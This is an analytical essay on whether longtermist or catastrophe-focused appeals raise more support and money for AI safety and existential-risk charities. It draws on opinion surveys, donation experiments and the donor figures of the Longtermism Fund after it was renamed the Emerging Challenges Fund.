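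The comparison is a little unfair to longtermism, though, because its description states a moral view and mentions no danger, whereas most of the others describe people trying to achieve something. Replying to a reader, the researchers suggested several possible reasons for the low ratings: the description was abstract, it referred to effects thousands of years away, and the name ends in "ism", which may make it sound like an ideology. They tested only one wording of each idea, so they cannot tell which of these mattered. They also thought that an argument against short-term thinking might appeal to the public but would be hard to build a movement's brand on.

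### Specific dangers and broad ideas

A fundraiser who drops longtermist appeals still has to choose between naming one danger and naming the whole category. Rethink Priorities tested this on about 1,200 UK adults, who each rated seven items by name and description. Before releasing the results, the group included the wording in one of its forecasting questions, *Would UK respondents like "effective altruism" or "Global catastrophic risk reduction" more?* The survey described AI safety as "Ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation" and pandemic preparedness in terms of health systems that can detect and respond to outbreaks. The descriptions of longtermism and global catastrophic risk reduction were the same as in the American study, and climate change action represented more familiar causes.

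| Item | Mean rating (1–7) | Chance that a person rates AI safety higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | – |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | about 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | about 78% |

Pandemic preparedness scored close to AI safety, while effective altruism and climate change action scored about the same as effective giving. Naming a single danger therefore had no clear advantage over naming the category. A catastrophe fund does not seem to lose support among the British public by covering AI, pandemics and nuclear war together.

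The last column gives the probability of superiority, where 50% means no difference between two items. It shows how widespread a preference is, which the means do not. If two people in ten rated AI safety 7 and longtermism 1, and the other eight gave both a 6, the means would be 6.2 and 5.0, nearly as far apart as in the real study, yet only two people would prefer AI safety. The 78% shows that the real preference was widespread and not due to a few people who hated longtermism. Rethink Priorities estimates that people would prefer even effective giving, the next lowest item, to longtermism by about 70% to 30%.

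All the same, 4.75 is above neutral. The average British participant mildly liked longtermism and liked everything else on the list more.

The gap might also shrink outside a survey. Each participant rated all seven items and probably judged them against one another, but a potential donor usually reads one appeal at a time. Someone who gives longtermism a 4 just after giving AI safety a 6 might have given it a 5 on its own. Rethink Priorities acknowledges this weakness and says that showing each person a single framing would give a better estimate. It hopes to do this with realistic adverts and to measure whether people want to join a mailing list. The pilot samples were also too small to detect differences unless they were fairly large.

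The British participants also chose the topic they would most like to learn more about, which is perhaps closer to donating than liking a description is. Global catastrophic risk reduction came first, with AI safety close behind and longtermism last. Pandemic preparedness did much worse here than in the ratings. After COVID-19, people may have felt they already knew enough about it.

Forecasters did badly at predicting these results. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, traders gave effective giving a 72% chance of beating AI safety and effective altruism a 67% chance of beating global catastrophic risk reduction. They were wrong on four of the six questions, even though the group had asked only about differences it already knew to be statistically significant. They correctly expected existential risk reduction to beat longtermism. Charity staff who choose a name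 by discussing it among themselves have little reason to think they would predict the public's preferences better.

### Mentioning extinction

An appeal can mention the end of humanity without mentioning future generations. Rethink Priorities tested the effect of this, among other things, in a study of about 1,400 US adults. Participants read short descriptions of eight causes and rated how much they would like a movement that promoted giving resources to each. For each cause, a random half saw a moderate description and the rest saw one the researchers expected to be more controversial.

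The moderate description of AI risk was the sentence about research and regulation that the British participants also saw. The controversial one was about preventing "possible threats from advanced artificial intelligence, which could threaten the extinction of humanity". For pandemics, the controversial version mentioned man-made illnesses and the possible destruction of humanity.

People generally liked the controversial versions less, but the size of the drop varied widely. It was large for factory farming, where the stronger version included campaigning against eating animal products, and for the welfare of AI systems that might be conscious. There was no apparent drop for pandemics, where the stronger version talked about humanity's destruction. The researchers suspect that COVID-19 had made such talk sound less alarmist, and they would not assume the same of other threats.

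The two AI descriptions differ in more than whether they mention extinction. Only the moderate one includes a promise of research and regulation, which many people may want for reasons unrelated to survival. A fairer test would include that promise in both descriptions and mention extinction in only one.

In a 2023 Rethink Priorities poll of 2,407 US adults, 58% supported a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority like pandemics and nuclear war. According to David Moss, Rethink Priorities' research director, the median American in another of the group's surveys from around that time put the probability that AI leads to extinction at 15%, far above the 1% on which Nanda bases his argument.

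Most people don't name AI when asked an open question about what could cause human extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory, which studies public awareness of these dangers, asks people to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, and counts anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers as aware of the risk. In its most recent survey, 24% of Americans mentioned one of these. The figure is rough, because the Observatory recruits only 300 people at a time, through a website for paid survey participants. But if even half of Americans had a settled belief that AI has a 15% chance of ending humanity, far more of them should have named it. The 15% looks more like a number people produce when asked for one, so a fundraiser who writes about extinction from AI should expect to explain the danger from the beginning.

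Articles and videos may be able to do some of that explaining. Barten's *Paper summary* describes how Alexia Georgiadis of the Observatory showed media items about AI to American and Dutch participants and measured how their awareness of the risk changed. But awareness differs from liking and is further from giving. A frightening video could leave someone better informed but less inclined to donate.

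Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have not led to lasting public action on AI, and that concern rises when messages are about nearer harms such as lost jobs. They think people avoid the thought of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and find nothing in their own lives to connect with extinction. They focus on public pressure for regulation, so their argument only partly applies to fundraising. A donor who gives because she fears for her job may expect the charity to protect jobs, which a charity that tests AI systems for deception cannot promise to do.

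### Grandchildren and the far future

Earlier tests had given longtermists more encouragement. In his 2022 reply to Alexander, MacAskill wrote that the educated public reacted about equally well to longtermism and existential risk, and that longtermism did better if anything. He was relying on message tests that Rethink Priorities had run, and he quoted the three messages that had done best:

- COVID-19 showed how much damage an unforeseen event can do, so we must prepare for pandemics and for other risks to humanity's long-term future.
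- Each threat may be unlikely in any one year, but the odds that your children or grandchildren will face one are uncomfortably high.
- We should ensure a good future for our grandchildren and for their children too.

One reader objected that the first two messages are mainly about risk, and suspected that even the third succeeded partly because it promised a good future. The same reader could not find the results on Rethink Priorities' website. The results came from the group's private commissions, which make up more than 80% of its projects and which it mostly cannot share. Readers of MacAskill's reply could therefore see the three winning messages but not the losing ones or the margins.

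People liked the third message even though it is still a longtermist framing, resting entirely on the value of future generations. The time span may explain why this differs from the 2024 results. The 2024 studies described longtermism as a moral view about a future up to thousands of years away, while the successful message went no further than great-grandchildren. People may care a good deal about great-grandchildren and very little about someone born in the year 4000. The words "long-term" do not seem to be the problem, because "long-term risk" and "global catastrophic risk" were the two best terms for the danger in the earlier tests, and both did a fair amount better than "existential risk".

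Bad publicity after the collapse of FTX might also have hurt longtermism between the two sets of tests. It probably explains little of the public's reaction, because few Americans had heard of effective altruism.

Rethink Priorities says its 2024 results do not rule out that a longtermist message could do better than one about catastrophe. A full argument for longtermism may also be more persuasive than a one-sentence definition. *Longtermist Education Interventions Increase Concern for and Action to Protect Future Generations* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024) reports three preregistered studies in which people became more concerned about future generations after learning about the philosophical case for longtermism.

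AI's position changed more than longtermism's. The earlier research did not include a message about AI risk, but respondents said how much the government should prepare for each of about ten dangers, and AI came last. Two years later, AI safety was at or near the top of the British list. ChatGPT came out between the surveys, and the questions differed, so the results cannot show how much opinion moved. Still, they suggest that a 2022 ranking of causes is a poor guide to what the public will like now.

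MacAskill warned in the same reply that small changes of wording can produce very different reactions, as with "we care about future generations" and "we care about the unborn". Moss (2025) reports in *Framing EA* that taglines for effective altruism did worse among 1,453 US adults when they contained "doing good better", the title of MacAskill's first book. In a second survey of 1,006 people, which compared pairs of taglines that differed only in that phrase, "a framework for doing the most good" drew considerably more support and curiosity than "a framework for doing good better". These surveys did not include longtermism, but they suggest that the 2024 studies, which used a single description of longtermism, are weak evidence of how people would react to other descriptions.

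### Age and party

Younger people rated longtermism higher than older people did in both the United States and Britain, but even they rated it poorly. The American trend also depends partly on the youngest and oldest age groups, which had few respondents. By contrast, in the AI part of Rethink Priorities' *Pulse 2024* (2024), older adults were the most receptive to statements that AI poses a significant danger, though Americans of all ages tended to agree with them. Older adults were also the most opposed to speeding up AI. A charity whose supporters are mostly retired therefore has more reason than a student group to write about the danger of AI and leave out the far future.

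Party matters less for AI than for most of the causes in these surveys. In the study of moderate and controversial descriptions, all eight causes appealed most to Democrats and least to Republicans, with the widest gap on climate change. But Jacomassi notes in *Which charitable causes do U.S. adults care most about?* that support for work on AI risk was fairly even across the parties in a larger survey from 2025. An AI safety charity can therefore approach Republican donors without having to overcome the partisan divide that a climate charity would face.

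These surveys all cover the general public, so they bear most directly on small donors outside EA. A representative sample of 1,200 people will include hardly any major donors, who could easily react differently. Moss says the group is now working on a study that compares AI with EA framings and the people recruited through each.

### Support for donations

Liking AI safety more than longtermism also doesn't mean wanting anyone to fund it. Rethink Priorities measured support for funding more directly in Pulse, a repeated survey of American attitudes to charitable causes. In the wave run between February and April 2025, 2,835 US adults rated how far they supported or opposed donors giving money to each of ten causes, on a scale from −3 to +3.

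| Cause | Support for donations (−3 to +3) |
|---|---|
| Cancer research | 2.4 |
| Mental health | 2.2 |
| AI risk | 1.1 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1.1 |

AI risk and nuclear weapons were at the bottom of the list. On a scale shifted to run from 1 to 7, AI risk scores 5.1 and cancer research 6.4, while AI safety had scored 6.00 in Britain. Country and wording may account for part of the difference between the two AI scores, since one survey named "AI risk" and the other "AI safety". The surveys also listed different causes alongside AI. AI safety does well in a list made up mostly of the EA movement's own ideas, but badly beside cancer. *Pulse 2024* (Elsey and Moss, 2024), which reports the first wave of Pulse and covered 4,890 adults in 2024, found slightly more support for donations to farmed animal welfare than to AI risk.

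Fundraisers who write to the public compete with cancer charities, so the Pulse ranking gives them more reason for caution. But it measures approval of other people's donations, and respondents don't have to give anything themselves. Experiments that record what people actually donate are a stricter test.

Nuclear weapons were an exception in both waves. In 2025 Americans rated the problem 8.3 out of 10 for importance, fourth of the ten causes, but put it joint last for donations. For the other causes, support for donations closely matched importance. Elsey and Moss suspect that people don't know of any donation that would affect nuclear risk, or doubt that one could. If so, a nuclear charity would gain more by telling donors what their money pays for than by changing what it calls the danger.

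## Do appeals to the future change what people give?

Nobody appears to have published a randomised test of longtermist against non-longtermist appeals for an AI safety charity or any other existential risk charity. The Oregon Research Institute's *The End of the World*, a project that began in May 2025, will test messages about extinction. Its stated aim is to explain why people intend to protect themselves or look for information, which are both quite different from donating.

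The experiments closest to existential risk fundraising raised money for clean air, trees and a fund devoted to the long-term future. They suggest that an appeal raises slightly less money when its beneficiaries live centuries from now. An appeal about one person who will be an adult in 2050 looks more promising than a philosophical argument about everyone who might ever live, but the evidence for this is weak.

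### The same charity, now or in 200 years

Coleman and DeSteno (2024), in *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, came closest to comparing the two framings directly. They asked 2,448 people to divide $20 between themselves and the Clean Air Task Force, a charity that reduces air pollution, and promised to carry out the decisions of five people picked at random. Half read that donations help people with asthma and other lung diseases today, and the other half read that donations help people who will have these diseases in 200 years. The descriptions were otherwise the same. The first group gave an average of $10.50 and the second gave $9.89, about 6% less.

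This gap was 0.09 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). Psychologists conventionally call a gap of 0.2 standard deviations a small effect.

Coleman and DeSteno think people give less to future people because they feel less empathy for them. In another of their experiments, people expected a woman who breaks her ankle in 25 years to feel about as much pain as one who breaks it today, but they were less distressed for her. After spending half a minute picturing the face of someone ill in 200 years and the sounds she made, people felt as much empathy for her as for someone ill today. Coleman and DeSteno did not test whether this exercise increased donations. In the donation experiment, people rated their empathy only after deciding what to give, so some may have reported feelings that matched their gift.

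The result slightly favours the non-longtermist framing, but the descriptions left out the best argument on each side. A longtermist would tell donors that far more people could live in the future than are alive today, whereas both descriptions mentioned only "many people". A fundraiser for AI safety can warn donors that they and their children might die, which a clean air charity cannot plausibly do. The gap for AI safety could therefore be larger or smaller than 6%, or could favour the longtermist framing.

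Charities often show donors a picture of one child because a single identifiable victim can move people more than a statistic. This should favour appeals about people alive now, but an AI safety charity can't show a victim of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so the closest it can come to an identifiable victim is the reader's own family.

An abstract argument can also raise money without a picture. Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, tested the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that if we would save a child drowning in a shallow pond, we should also help children far away. The argument persuaded people to donate, and its effect did not differ significantly from that of an image of a single child in need. But Singer's argument concerns children who already exist, so this result supports longtermist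 appeals only indirectly.

### Ten minutes of philosophy

The longtermist argument has increased donations in at least one experiment. In the second of their three studies of longtermist education, Syropoulos and colleagues randomly assigned 969 Americans to one of three activities. Some read four pages of *What We Owe the Future* and spent at least three minutes writing about them. Others watched ten minutes of a lecture by MacAskill, and the rest filled in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then decided how much of a $10 prize they would give, if they won it, to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports organisations working to safeguard humanity's future. The readers gave 0.21 standard deviations more than the questionnaire group, and the viewers gave 0.19 more.

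The argument probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because the readers gave more than the questionnaire group but did not agree with longtermism significantly more. Spending several minutes thinking about other people's welfare may make anyone more generous, or participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

The third study, with 844 people, had a better comparison because the control group also watched a ten-minute philosophy lecture, but on a different subject. Participants could then earn money for the same fund by searching pages of numbers for those with an odd first digit and an even second digit. MacAskill's lecture again raised agreement with longtermism, from 66 to 71 on a 100-point scale, but both groups volunteered for about 3.4 pages out of a possible 15. The researchers emphasise that people who agreed more with longtermism volunteered for more pages.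 A fundraiser would care more that the lecture earned the fund nothing extra. This may be because the control lecture was a fairer comparison, or because it is harder to persuade people to do a tedious task than to donate.

None of the three studies included an appeal about people alive now, so they don't show whether a ten-minute appeal about how AI could kill the viewer would have raised more or less than MacAskill's lecture.

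The same researchers report that just under a quarter of people in their samples agree strongly with longtermist statements about both near and distant generations. That could be a large group of potential donors. In the study with the $10 prize, people who agreed more gave more, but they might have been just as generous to a malaria charity, because people who care strongly about future generations also tend to care more about other people in general.

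### Legacy and a letter to 2050

Fundraisers can appeal to the future without making a philosophical argument. Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015), in *How Will I Be Remembered?*, asked about half of 312 Americans to write a short essay on what they wanted future generations to remember them for. The control group wrote nothing. Everyone then had a chance to win $10 and could promise part of it to Trees for the Future, an environmental charity. Those who wrote the essay promised $3.34 on average, about 45% more than the control group's $2.31.

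The proposed explanation is that people want to leave something good behind, and that thinking about this makes a distant benefit feel like their own achievement. This favours a longtermist framing that centres on the donor instead of the number of future lives. Such a framing might suit a wealthy person who would otherwise pay for a university building. In follow-up experiments, Zaval and colleagues also found signs that the appeal works only when people feel some control over the outcome. Someone who gives $50 to AI safety may not feel that control, and no donor can identify a disaster that their money prevented.

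A much larger experiment has since cast doubt on the legacy effect. In *Responsibility to future generations*, Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024) assigned 3,175 people to one of six short activities, then offered them the same choice between keeping $10 they might receive and giving to Trees for the Future.

| Activity before the donation decision | Average gift | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|
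| Writing about one's daily routine (control) | $3.31 | – |
| Writing a letter to someone who will be 28 in 2050 | $3.80 | +$0.49 |
| Writing about one's legacy | $3.57 | +$0.26 |
| Watching a video on preserving the Grand Canyon | $3.54 | +$0.23 |
| Writing about sacrifices by past generations | $3.47 | +$0.16 |
| Reading 385 words of *What We Owe the Future* | $3.45 | +$0.14 |

Only the letter made a statistically significant difference. The legacy essay's effect was a quarter of its size in the original experiment and could easily have been due to chance. Its plausible range ran from a loss of 11 cents to a gain of 64 cents, well short of the $1.03 that Zaval and colleagues found. The effect may have been smaller partly because the new control group also had to write something.

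The letter and the excerpt from MacAskill's book offer the closest comparison of a warm appeal with the philosophical argument. The letter-writers addressed one person born in 2022 and explained what they could do today to give that person a sustainable future. In the excerpt, MacAskill argues that future people matter in general. The letter raised average gifts by 15% and the excerpt by 4%.

I would not build a campaign on that difference.

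A fundraiser would be unwise to conclude that the letter works better than the MacAskill excerpt. The 35-cent gap between them could be due to chance, and the letter's own result narrowly fails the stricter standard that statisticians often apply when a study tests five treatments. The letter was also about sustainability, which suits a tree charity, while the excerpt was not. MacAskill's argument did better when the money went to the Long-Term Future Fund, though people also spent longer on it there.

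Because the person who receives the letter is already alive, a letter about her safety has a non-longtermist framing by the definitions used here, even though it asks donors to think about 2050. An AI safety charity could ask people to write to a child born this year without mentioning anyone who doesn't yet exist. An appeal to grandchildren is also non-longtermist if the grandchildren have been born, and becomes longtermist only if it extends to later generations.

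Many people also feel a duty to their descendants. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues analysed European surveys from 2009 to 2011 with 109,513 respondents in 34 countries. Most people in every country except Latvia (48%) agreed that reforms should benefit future generations even at some sacrifice now. Political views made almost no difference. In the United States, Republicans and independents felt more responsible for future generations than for reducing climate change.

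Duty is therefore a reason to use a longtermist framing when the cause divides the political parties, as climate change does. AI safety has less to gain from this framing, because support for it is already fairly even across the parties. People also accept a duty much more readily than they donate to fulfil it. All five activities in the tree experiment made people feel more responsible for future generations, but only one significantly raised donations.

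### Large numbers and the end of humanity

The philosophical argument relies on donors sharing Parfit's view that extinction is far worse than a disaster that leaves survivors. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested whether people share this view, using a version of Parfit's thought experiment in which the smaller catastrophe kills 80% of people. They counted someone as finding extinction uniquely bad if she thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse than the step from no deaths to 80%.

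| What participants read | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes only | 23% | 19% |
| A reminder that survivors could recover and have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| A description of a very long and extremely good future | 77% | 67% |

The percentages exclude people who did not rank the three outcomes in the expected order. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and overlook what comes later. When the victims were zebras instead of humans, more people found extinction uniquely bad, presumably because they felt less for the individual animals.

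A short appeal about catastrophe therefore loses little by leaving out extinction, since most people think a disaster that kills billions is nearly as bad. A longtermist who has room for an extra paragraph can change many people's minds about this, especially by describing how good the future could be. But participants only compared outcomes and did not have to give anything up.

People's priorities seem harder to move. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants wanted society to spend much more on preventing extinction, but saw it as one important issue among several. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, while people typically thought it would have to be around 30% before preventing extinction became the top priority. Reasoned arguments did little to change how participants ranked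 it. This suggests fundraisers do better to ask for a share of someone's giving than to insist that existential risk comes first.

Larger numbers may not help much either. Coleman and DeSteno asked 672 people whether they would rather treat three people with a lung disease now or 300 people in 50 years. On average they leaned towards the three, although many probably expected medicine to improve by then. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) suggest that people also make such choices because future people are hypothetical as well as distant, and people dislike paying for uncertain benefits. Both reasons favour appeals about people alive now over an appeal to 100 trillion future lives.

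One study hints that longtermists could talk about the future without counting lives. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, people preferred a small humanity that lasts a long time, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger one that ends sooner. They seem to value humanity's survival for its own sake. An appeal like "Keep the human story going" might therefore work better than a very large number of future lives, but nobody has tested this with donations.

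### From a $10 prize to a real gift

Giving in these experiments costs participants almost nothing. If one of 969 participants will win $10, promising the whole prize costs each of them about one cent on average. In the clean air experiment, it cost about four cents. The low cost may explain why people offered roughly half of their $20, far more than most people would give of their own money to a charity they had just read about.

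The researchers also paid participants for their attention, whereas a real donor can delete an email after one line. Real donors have usually heard from several other charities in the same week, but participants could only keep the money or give it to the one charity on offer. The experiments therefore cannot detect whether gifts to that charity replace gifts to others.

It is also unclear whether the effects last. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an AI system or a professional canvasser talked with people to persuade them to give a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI system raised more. The researchers offered participants a new donation decision about four and a half months later and could not detect an effect of either kind of conversation, which is a concern for charities that rely on monthly gifts.

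Small gifts are more useful for comparing two appeals than for predicting how much either will raise, because most of these distortions affect both appeals alike. If the 6% gap from the clean air experiment held for a fund that raises $1,000,000 from small donors by writing about people alive now, the fund would raise about $58,000 less by writing about people 200 years from now. That is less than one major donor gives in a year. Like the surveys, these experiments cannot show how major donors would respond.

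## What happened when funds dropped the longtermist name?

Since 2022, public funds have raised money for existential risk work under several different names. Their donors give their own money, whereas participants in experiments give away a few dollars that a researcher has just handed them. The closest thing to a real test is the Longtermism Fund, which became the Emerging Challenges Fund in November 2023 and kept making the same kinds of grants. Its monthly receipts roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, but about four-fifths of the increase seems to have come through another fund, and too much else changed in those years to isolate the effect of the new name.

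### One fund under two names

Giving What We Can launched the Longtermism Fund on 11 August 2022 with Longview Philanthropy, an organisation that advises major donors. MacAskill's book went on sale five days later. Longview chose the grants and Giving What We Can wrote to the donors. *Announcing the Longtermism Fund* (Townsend, Sim and Kit, 2022) describes the fund's two aims as reducing existential and catastrophic risks and promoting longtermist ideas. The fund was meant for newcomers from the start, so it favoured established organisations whose work needed little explaining. Its founders hoped that, at best, it would grow as GiveWell had, to more than a hundred thousand donors.

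By late December 2022, the month after FTX collapsed, the Longtermism Fund had raised just over $175,000 from 295 donors, according to Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund December 2022 Grants Report* (2022). Giving then sped up while the fund still had "longtermism" in its name. It took in about $575,000 over the next eight months, reaching 598 donors and a total of over $750,000 by August, according to Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2023).

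Longview took full control that November, and past donors received an email about the new name on the 28th. Townsend (2023) wrote in *Evaluation report* that the fund's grantmaking had not materially changed. The new name left out "longtermism" but did not mention AI, pandemics or catastrophe, unlike the labels that later did well in surveys, which named a danger.

The managers also changed the fund's name before they changed the argument for it. In early 2024, after the renaming, Giving What We Can still introduced it as a fund for organisations "working to safeguard the long-term future of humanity", so donors were reading a longtermist appeal under a neutral name. By 2025, the page, Giving What We Can's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, described the fund's purpose as addressing "global security risks from emerging technologies".

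The table compiles what the fund's managers reported each year. The last column shows how much money came from the Risks and Resilience Fund, a separate fund that Giving What We Can set up in the same month as the renaming.

| Year | Received | Donors | Granted | Received through the Risks and Resilience Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, from August | over $175,000 | 295 | $175,000 | none |
| 2023 | about $575,000 by August | 598 since launch, by August | $732,000 | none |
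| 2024 | – | – | $1.29 million | about $200,000 |
| 2025 | $1.5 million by November | 2,171, probably since launch | six grants | about $640,000 |
| 2026 | – | more than 2,000 since launch | final round still to come | about $230,000 by June |

The last column converts pounds at $1.30 and euros at $1.10. A dash means there is no figure to compare, but the fund had given away about $2.2 million by the end of 2024, so it must have received at least $1.45 million between August 2023 and then.

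### 2,171 donors

Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025), posted that November, refers to "the $1.5M contributed by 2,171 donors in 2025". The donor figure needs careful reading, but it sounds like the number of people who gave in that single year. If so, the fund gained new supporters extremely fast after changing its name.

The figure of 2,171 donors is more likely to be the total since launch than the number who gave in 2025 alone. The closing notice on Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* gives "more than 2,000 donors" for the fund's whole life. If 2,171 people had given in 2025 alone, the lifetime total should also include everyone who gave only in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2026. A total of 2,700 would still be "more than 2,000", but a charity would be unlikely to round down that far.

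The $1.5 million, however, can't be a lifetime total, because the fund had already given away more than that by the end of 2024. The sentence therefore seems to combine one year's money with three years' donors. Dividing the money by the number of donors gives $691, which is not the average gift in any year.

How successful the new name looks depends on whether 2,171 is the fund's lifetime number of donors or the number who gave in 2025 alone. In its first year, as the Longtermism Fund, it gained about 50 donors a month. If 2,171 is the lifetime figure, it gained about 58 a month over the next 27 months, nearly all of them under the new name. If 2,171 is the figure for 2025, about 200 people gave for each month of the year, though many of them could have been existing supporters. The lifetime figure is the likelier reading, and it would mean the fund attracted new donors only slightly faster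 after it dropped "longtermism" from its name.

### Where the extra money came from

Receipts grew more than the number of donors did. The fund took in about $72,000 a month from December 2022 to August 2023, and about $143,000 a month in 2025 up to the November post. The earlier period includes the last days of December, when many Americans give for tax reasons, and the later one does not, so the comparison may understate the growth.

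Much of the difference came from the Risks and Resilience Fund, whose managers at Giving What We Can pool donations and pass them on to other funds. Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* lists every transfer. Between January and October 2025, the fund gave the Emerging Challenges Fund the equivalent of about $595,000, or about $57,000 a month. If the $1.5 million includes these transfers, everyone else gave about $86,000 a month, a fifth more than in 2023.

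| Monthly receipts | Dec 2022 – Aug 2023 | Jan – Nov 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Given to the fund directly | $72,000 | $86,000 |
| Passed on by the Risks and Resilience Fund | – | $57,000 |
| Total | $72,000 | $143,000 |

A single transfer in July 2025 included $325,156, over four times as much as any earlier dollar transfer. A few large gifts to the Risks and Resilience Fund that spring could explain its size. Without that transfer, 2025 would look much more like 2023.

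The transfers should count for something, since the donors behind them also responded to an appeal that avoided the word "longtermism". But some of them would probably have given to the Emerging Challenges Fund anyway. Giving What We Can created the pooled fund because donors often couldn't decide between the two funds it recommended for this kind of work. If a donor used to choose the Longtermism Fund and now ticks the default option, her gift appears in the table as new money through a new route, although her giving hasn't changed.

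### Giving What We Can's new category

The pooled fund was part of the wider relabelling of 2023, when Giving What We Can renamed its category for this work "reducing global catastrophic risks" so that both longtermists and other donors could give to it. Giving What We Can continued to recommend longtermist work. One of its researchers, replying to Barnes's criticism of the change, wrote that it would happily list an option that made sense only from a longtermist perspective. A donor who gave because she feared a pandemic in her own lifetime might therefore pay for something she would not have chosen. The pooled fund's early money was split equally between the two funds that Giving What We Can had already been recommending, the Emerging Challenges Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which had kept its longtermist name.

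The current appeal is more concrete. Giving What We Can's *You can help reduce the greatest risks to humanity* opens with a list of dangers: unsafe AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and stable totalitarianism. Visitors can then give to the Risks and Resilience Fund in one step.

That fund distributed about $400,000 in 2024 and $1.3 million in 2025. It is unclear whether the new label contributed to this growth, because the fund has never had a longtermist name and so there is no comparison. The fund also began as the suggested default on a website whose visitors have mostly come to give to charity, so it might have done well under almost any name.

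### What else changed at the time

Greater public awareness of AI risk is the most obvious alternative explanation for the growth in direct gifts. The Longtermism Fund opened before ChatGPT came out, and by 2025 far more people had heard warnings about advanced AI. If this awareness alone would have raised direct giving by a fifth over two years, the new name did not contribute to the growth.

FTX's collapse could have distorted the comparison in either direction. If it reduced giving to anything called longtermist only in 2023, some of the later growth was a recovery that would have happened under the old name too. If the damage lasted, the new name may have prevented a loss. The months before the collapse are no better a baseline, because Giving What We Can's *August Newsletter 2022* (2022) announced the fund and MacAskill's book together, when publicity for both was at its height.

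Giving What We Can also reviewed the fund in the month it was renamed, and recommended it. The fund had been on its recommended list before, but Townsend had asked 16 fundraising organisations which evaluators they would consider relying on after a favourable review, and six named Longview. Some of these may have started sending their own donors to the fund after the review. Those donors would have arrived soon after the name changed, for reasons unconnected with it.

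Townsend acknowledged a conflict of interest in the review. Giving What We Can had come up with the fund in 2022 and written its publicity. Partway through the review, it handed that role over to Longview, saying it did so to judge the fund more independently.

Donation matching can also distort totals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, received about $1.8 million from individual supporters in its 2025 fundraiser. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* gives the total after matching as $3.4 million. A fund that found a matching donor in the year it changed its name could nearly double its receipts without any additional gifts from the public. Longview's post gives a single total for 2025, which doesn't separate small gifts from large or matched ones.

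### The fund that kept its name

One way to account for these influences is to compare the renamed fund with a similar one that went through the same events but kept its name. The Long-Term Future Fund looks suitable. Its donors read the same news about FTX and AI, Giving What We Can recommended both funds in the same month, and the Risks and Resilience Fund treated the two equally. In 2025 they received $448,571.79 each in dollar transfers.

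Suppose gifts from individuals had grown by 50% at the Emerging Challenges Fund and by 40% at the Long-Term Future Fund. Most of the growth would then be due to things that affected both funds. The name, along with any other differences between the funds, could account for only the remaining ten percentage points.

To make this comparison, we would need to know what individuals gave to the Long-Term Future Fund each year, but the best-known figure is for grants. EA Funds, which ran the fund, counts more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, or nearly $4 million a year. The Emerging Challenges Fund managed less than $1 million a year over its four years, so the fund with the longtermist name was much larger.

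Yet this is weak evidence that the name made the difference. The Long-Term Future Fund started five years earlier, and some of its money came from an institution. In December 2023, Open Philanthropy gave EA Funds $5,026,513 for regranting and running costs. EA Funds ran several funds, so the Long-Term Future Fund may have received only part of this, but the whole grant was more than the Emerging Challenges Fund had given away by the time it announced its closure.

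The funds also made different kinds of grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's grants averaged about $43,000 and often went to one person at the start of a career. Giving What We Can mentions a $6,000 grant for a month spent reviewing research on how AI models learn from examples in a prompt. Longview preferred organisations whose work a newcomer could understand, such as the research group METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and received $220,000 in 2023. A donor might choose one fund over the other because of these differences, regardless of its name.

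Both funds closed in 2026, and neither cited its label as a reason. Longview Philanthropy said that a public fund covering several causes takes sustained time and attention, and that it is better placed to advise major donors. The Emerging Challenges Fund was a small part of Longview's work. Longview directed over $50 million in 2025, more than thirty times what the fund received.

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund thought their other work was more valuable. Their leader also wrote that the grants he was most excited about were often legally awkward for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds. The managers decided not to pass on the fund's name because its reputation rested on their judgement, which a new team had yet to match. Three-quarters of the remaining money was to go out mainly through a new grantmaking platform, Lightcone Commons, and the rest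 to a successor called the Transformative AI Fund.

EA Funds makes quite a different case to donors for the new fund. It expects far more money for AI safety soon, and argues that too few organisations are ready to use it. It says donors can help by funding projects early, when $25,000 may decide whether a trial goes ahead. This case doesn't depend on the interests of people in the far future. The new fund also has a narrower scope, covering pandemics and nuclear war only where they involve AI.

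The Transformative AI Fund opened with a seed grant of about $1 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund had set aside a quarter of its balance for that purpose. The first money spent under the AI label therefore came at least partly from people who had given to a fund for the long-term future, so the opening balance is not evidence that the new name attracted donors.

### A fund for people who are not longtermists

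The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) should have been a better test. Managers of the Long-Term Future Fund created it for outsiders in December 2023. One person involved described it as something to recommend to "non-EA, non-longtermist friends", for example in the technology industry, who worried about AI but had no time to investigate charities. At least at first, the two funds had largely the same staff.

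The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (2023) based its appeal on AI alone. Its launch announcement cited that year's rapid progress, growing concern among senior academics and governments, and the need for researchers who don't work for AI companies. It did not ask donors to think about distant generations.

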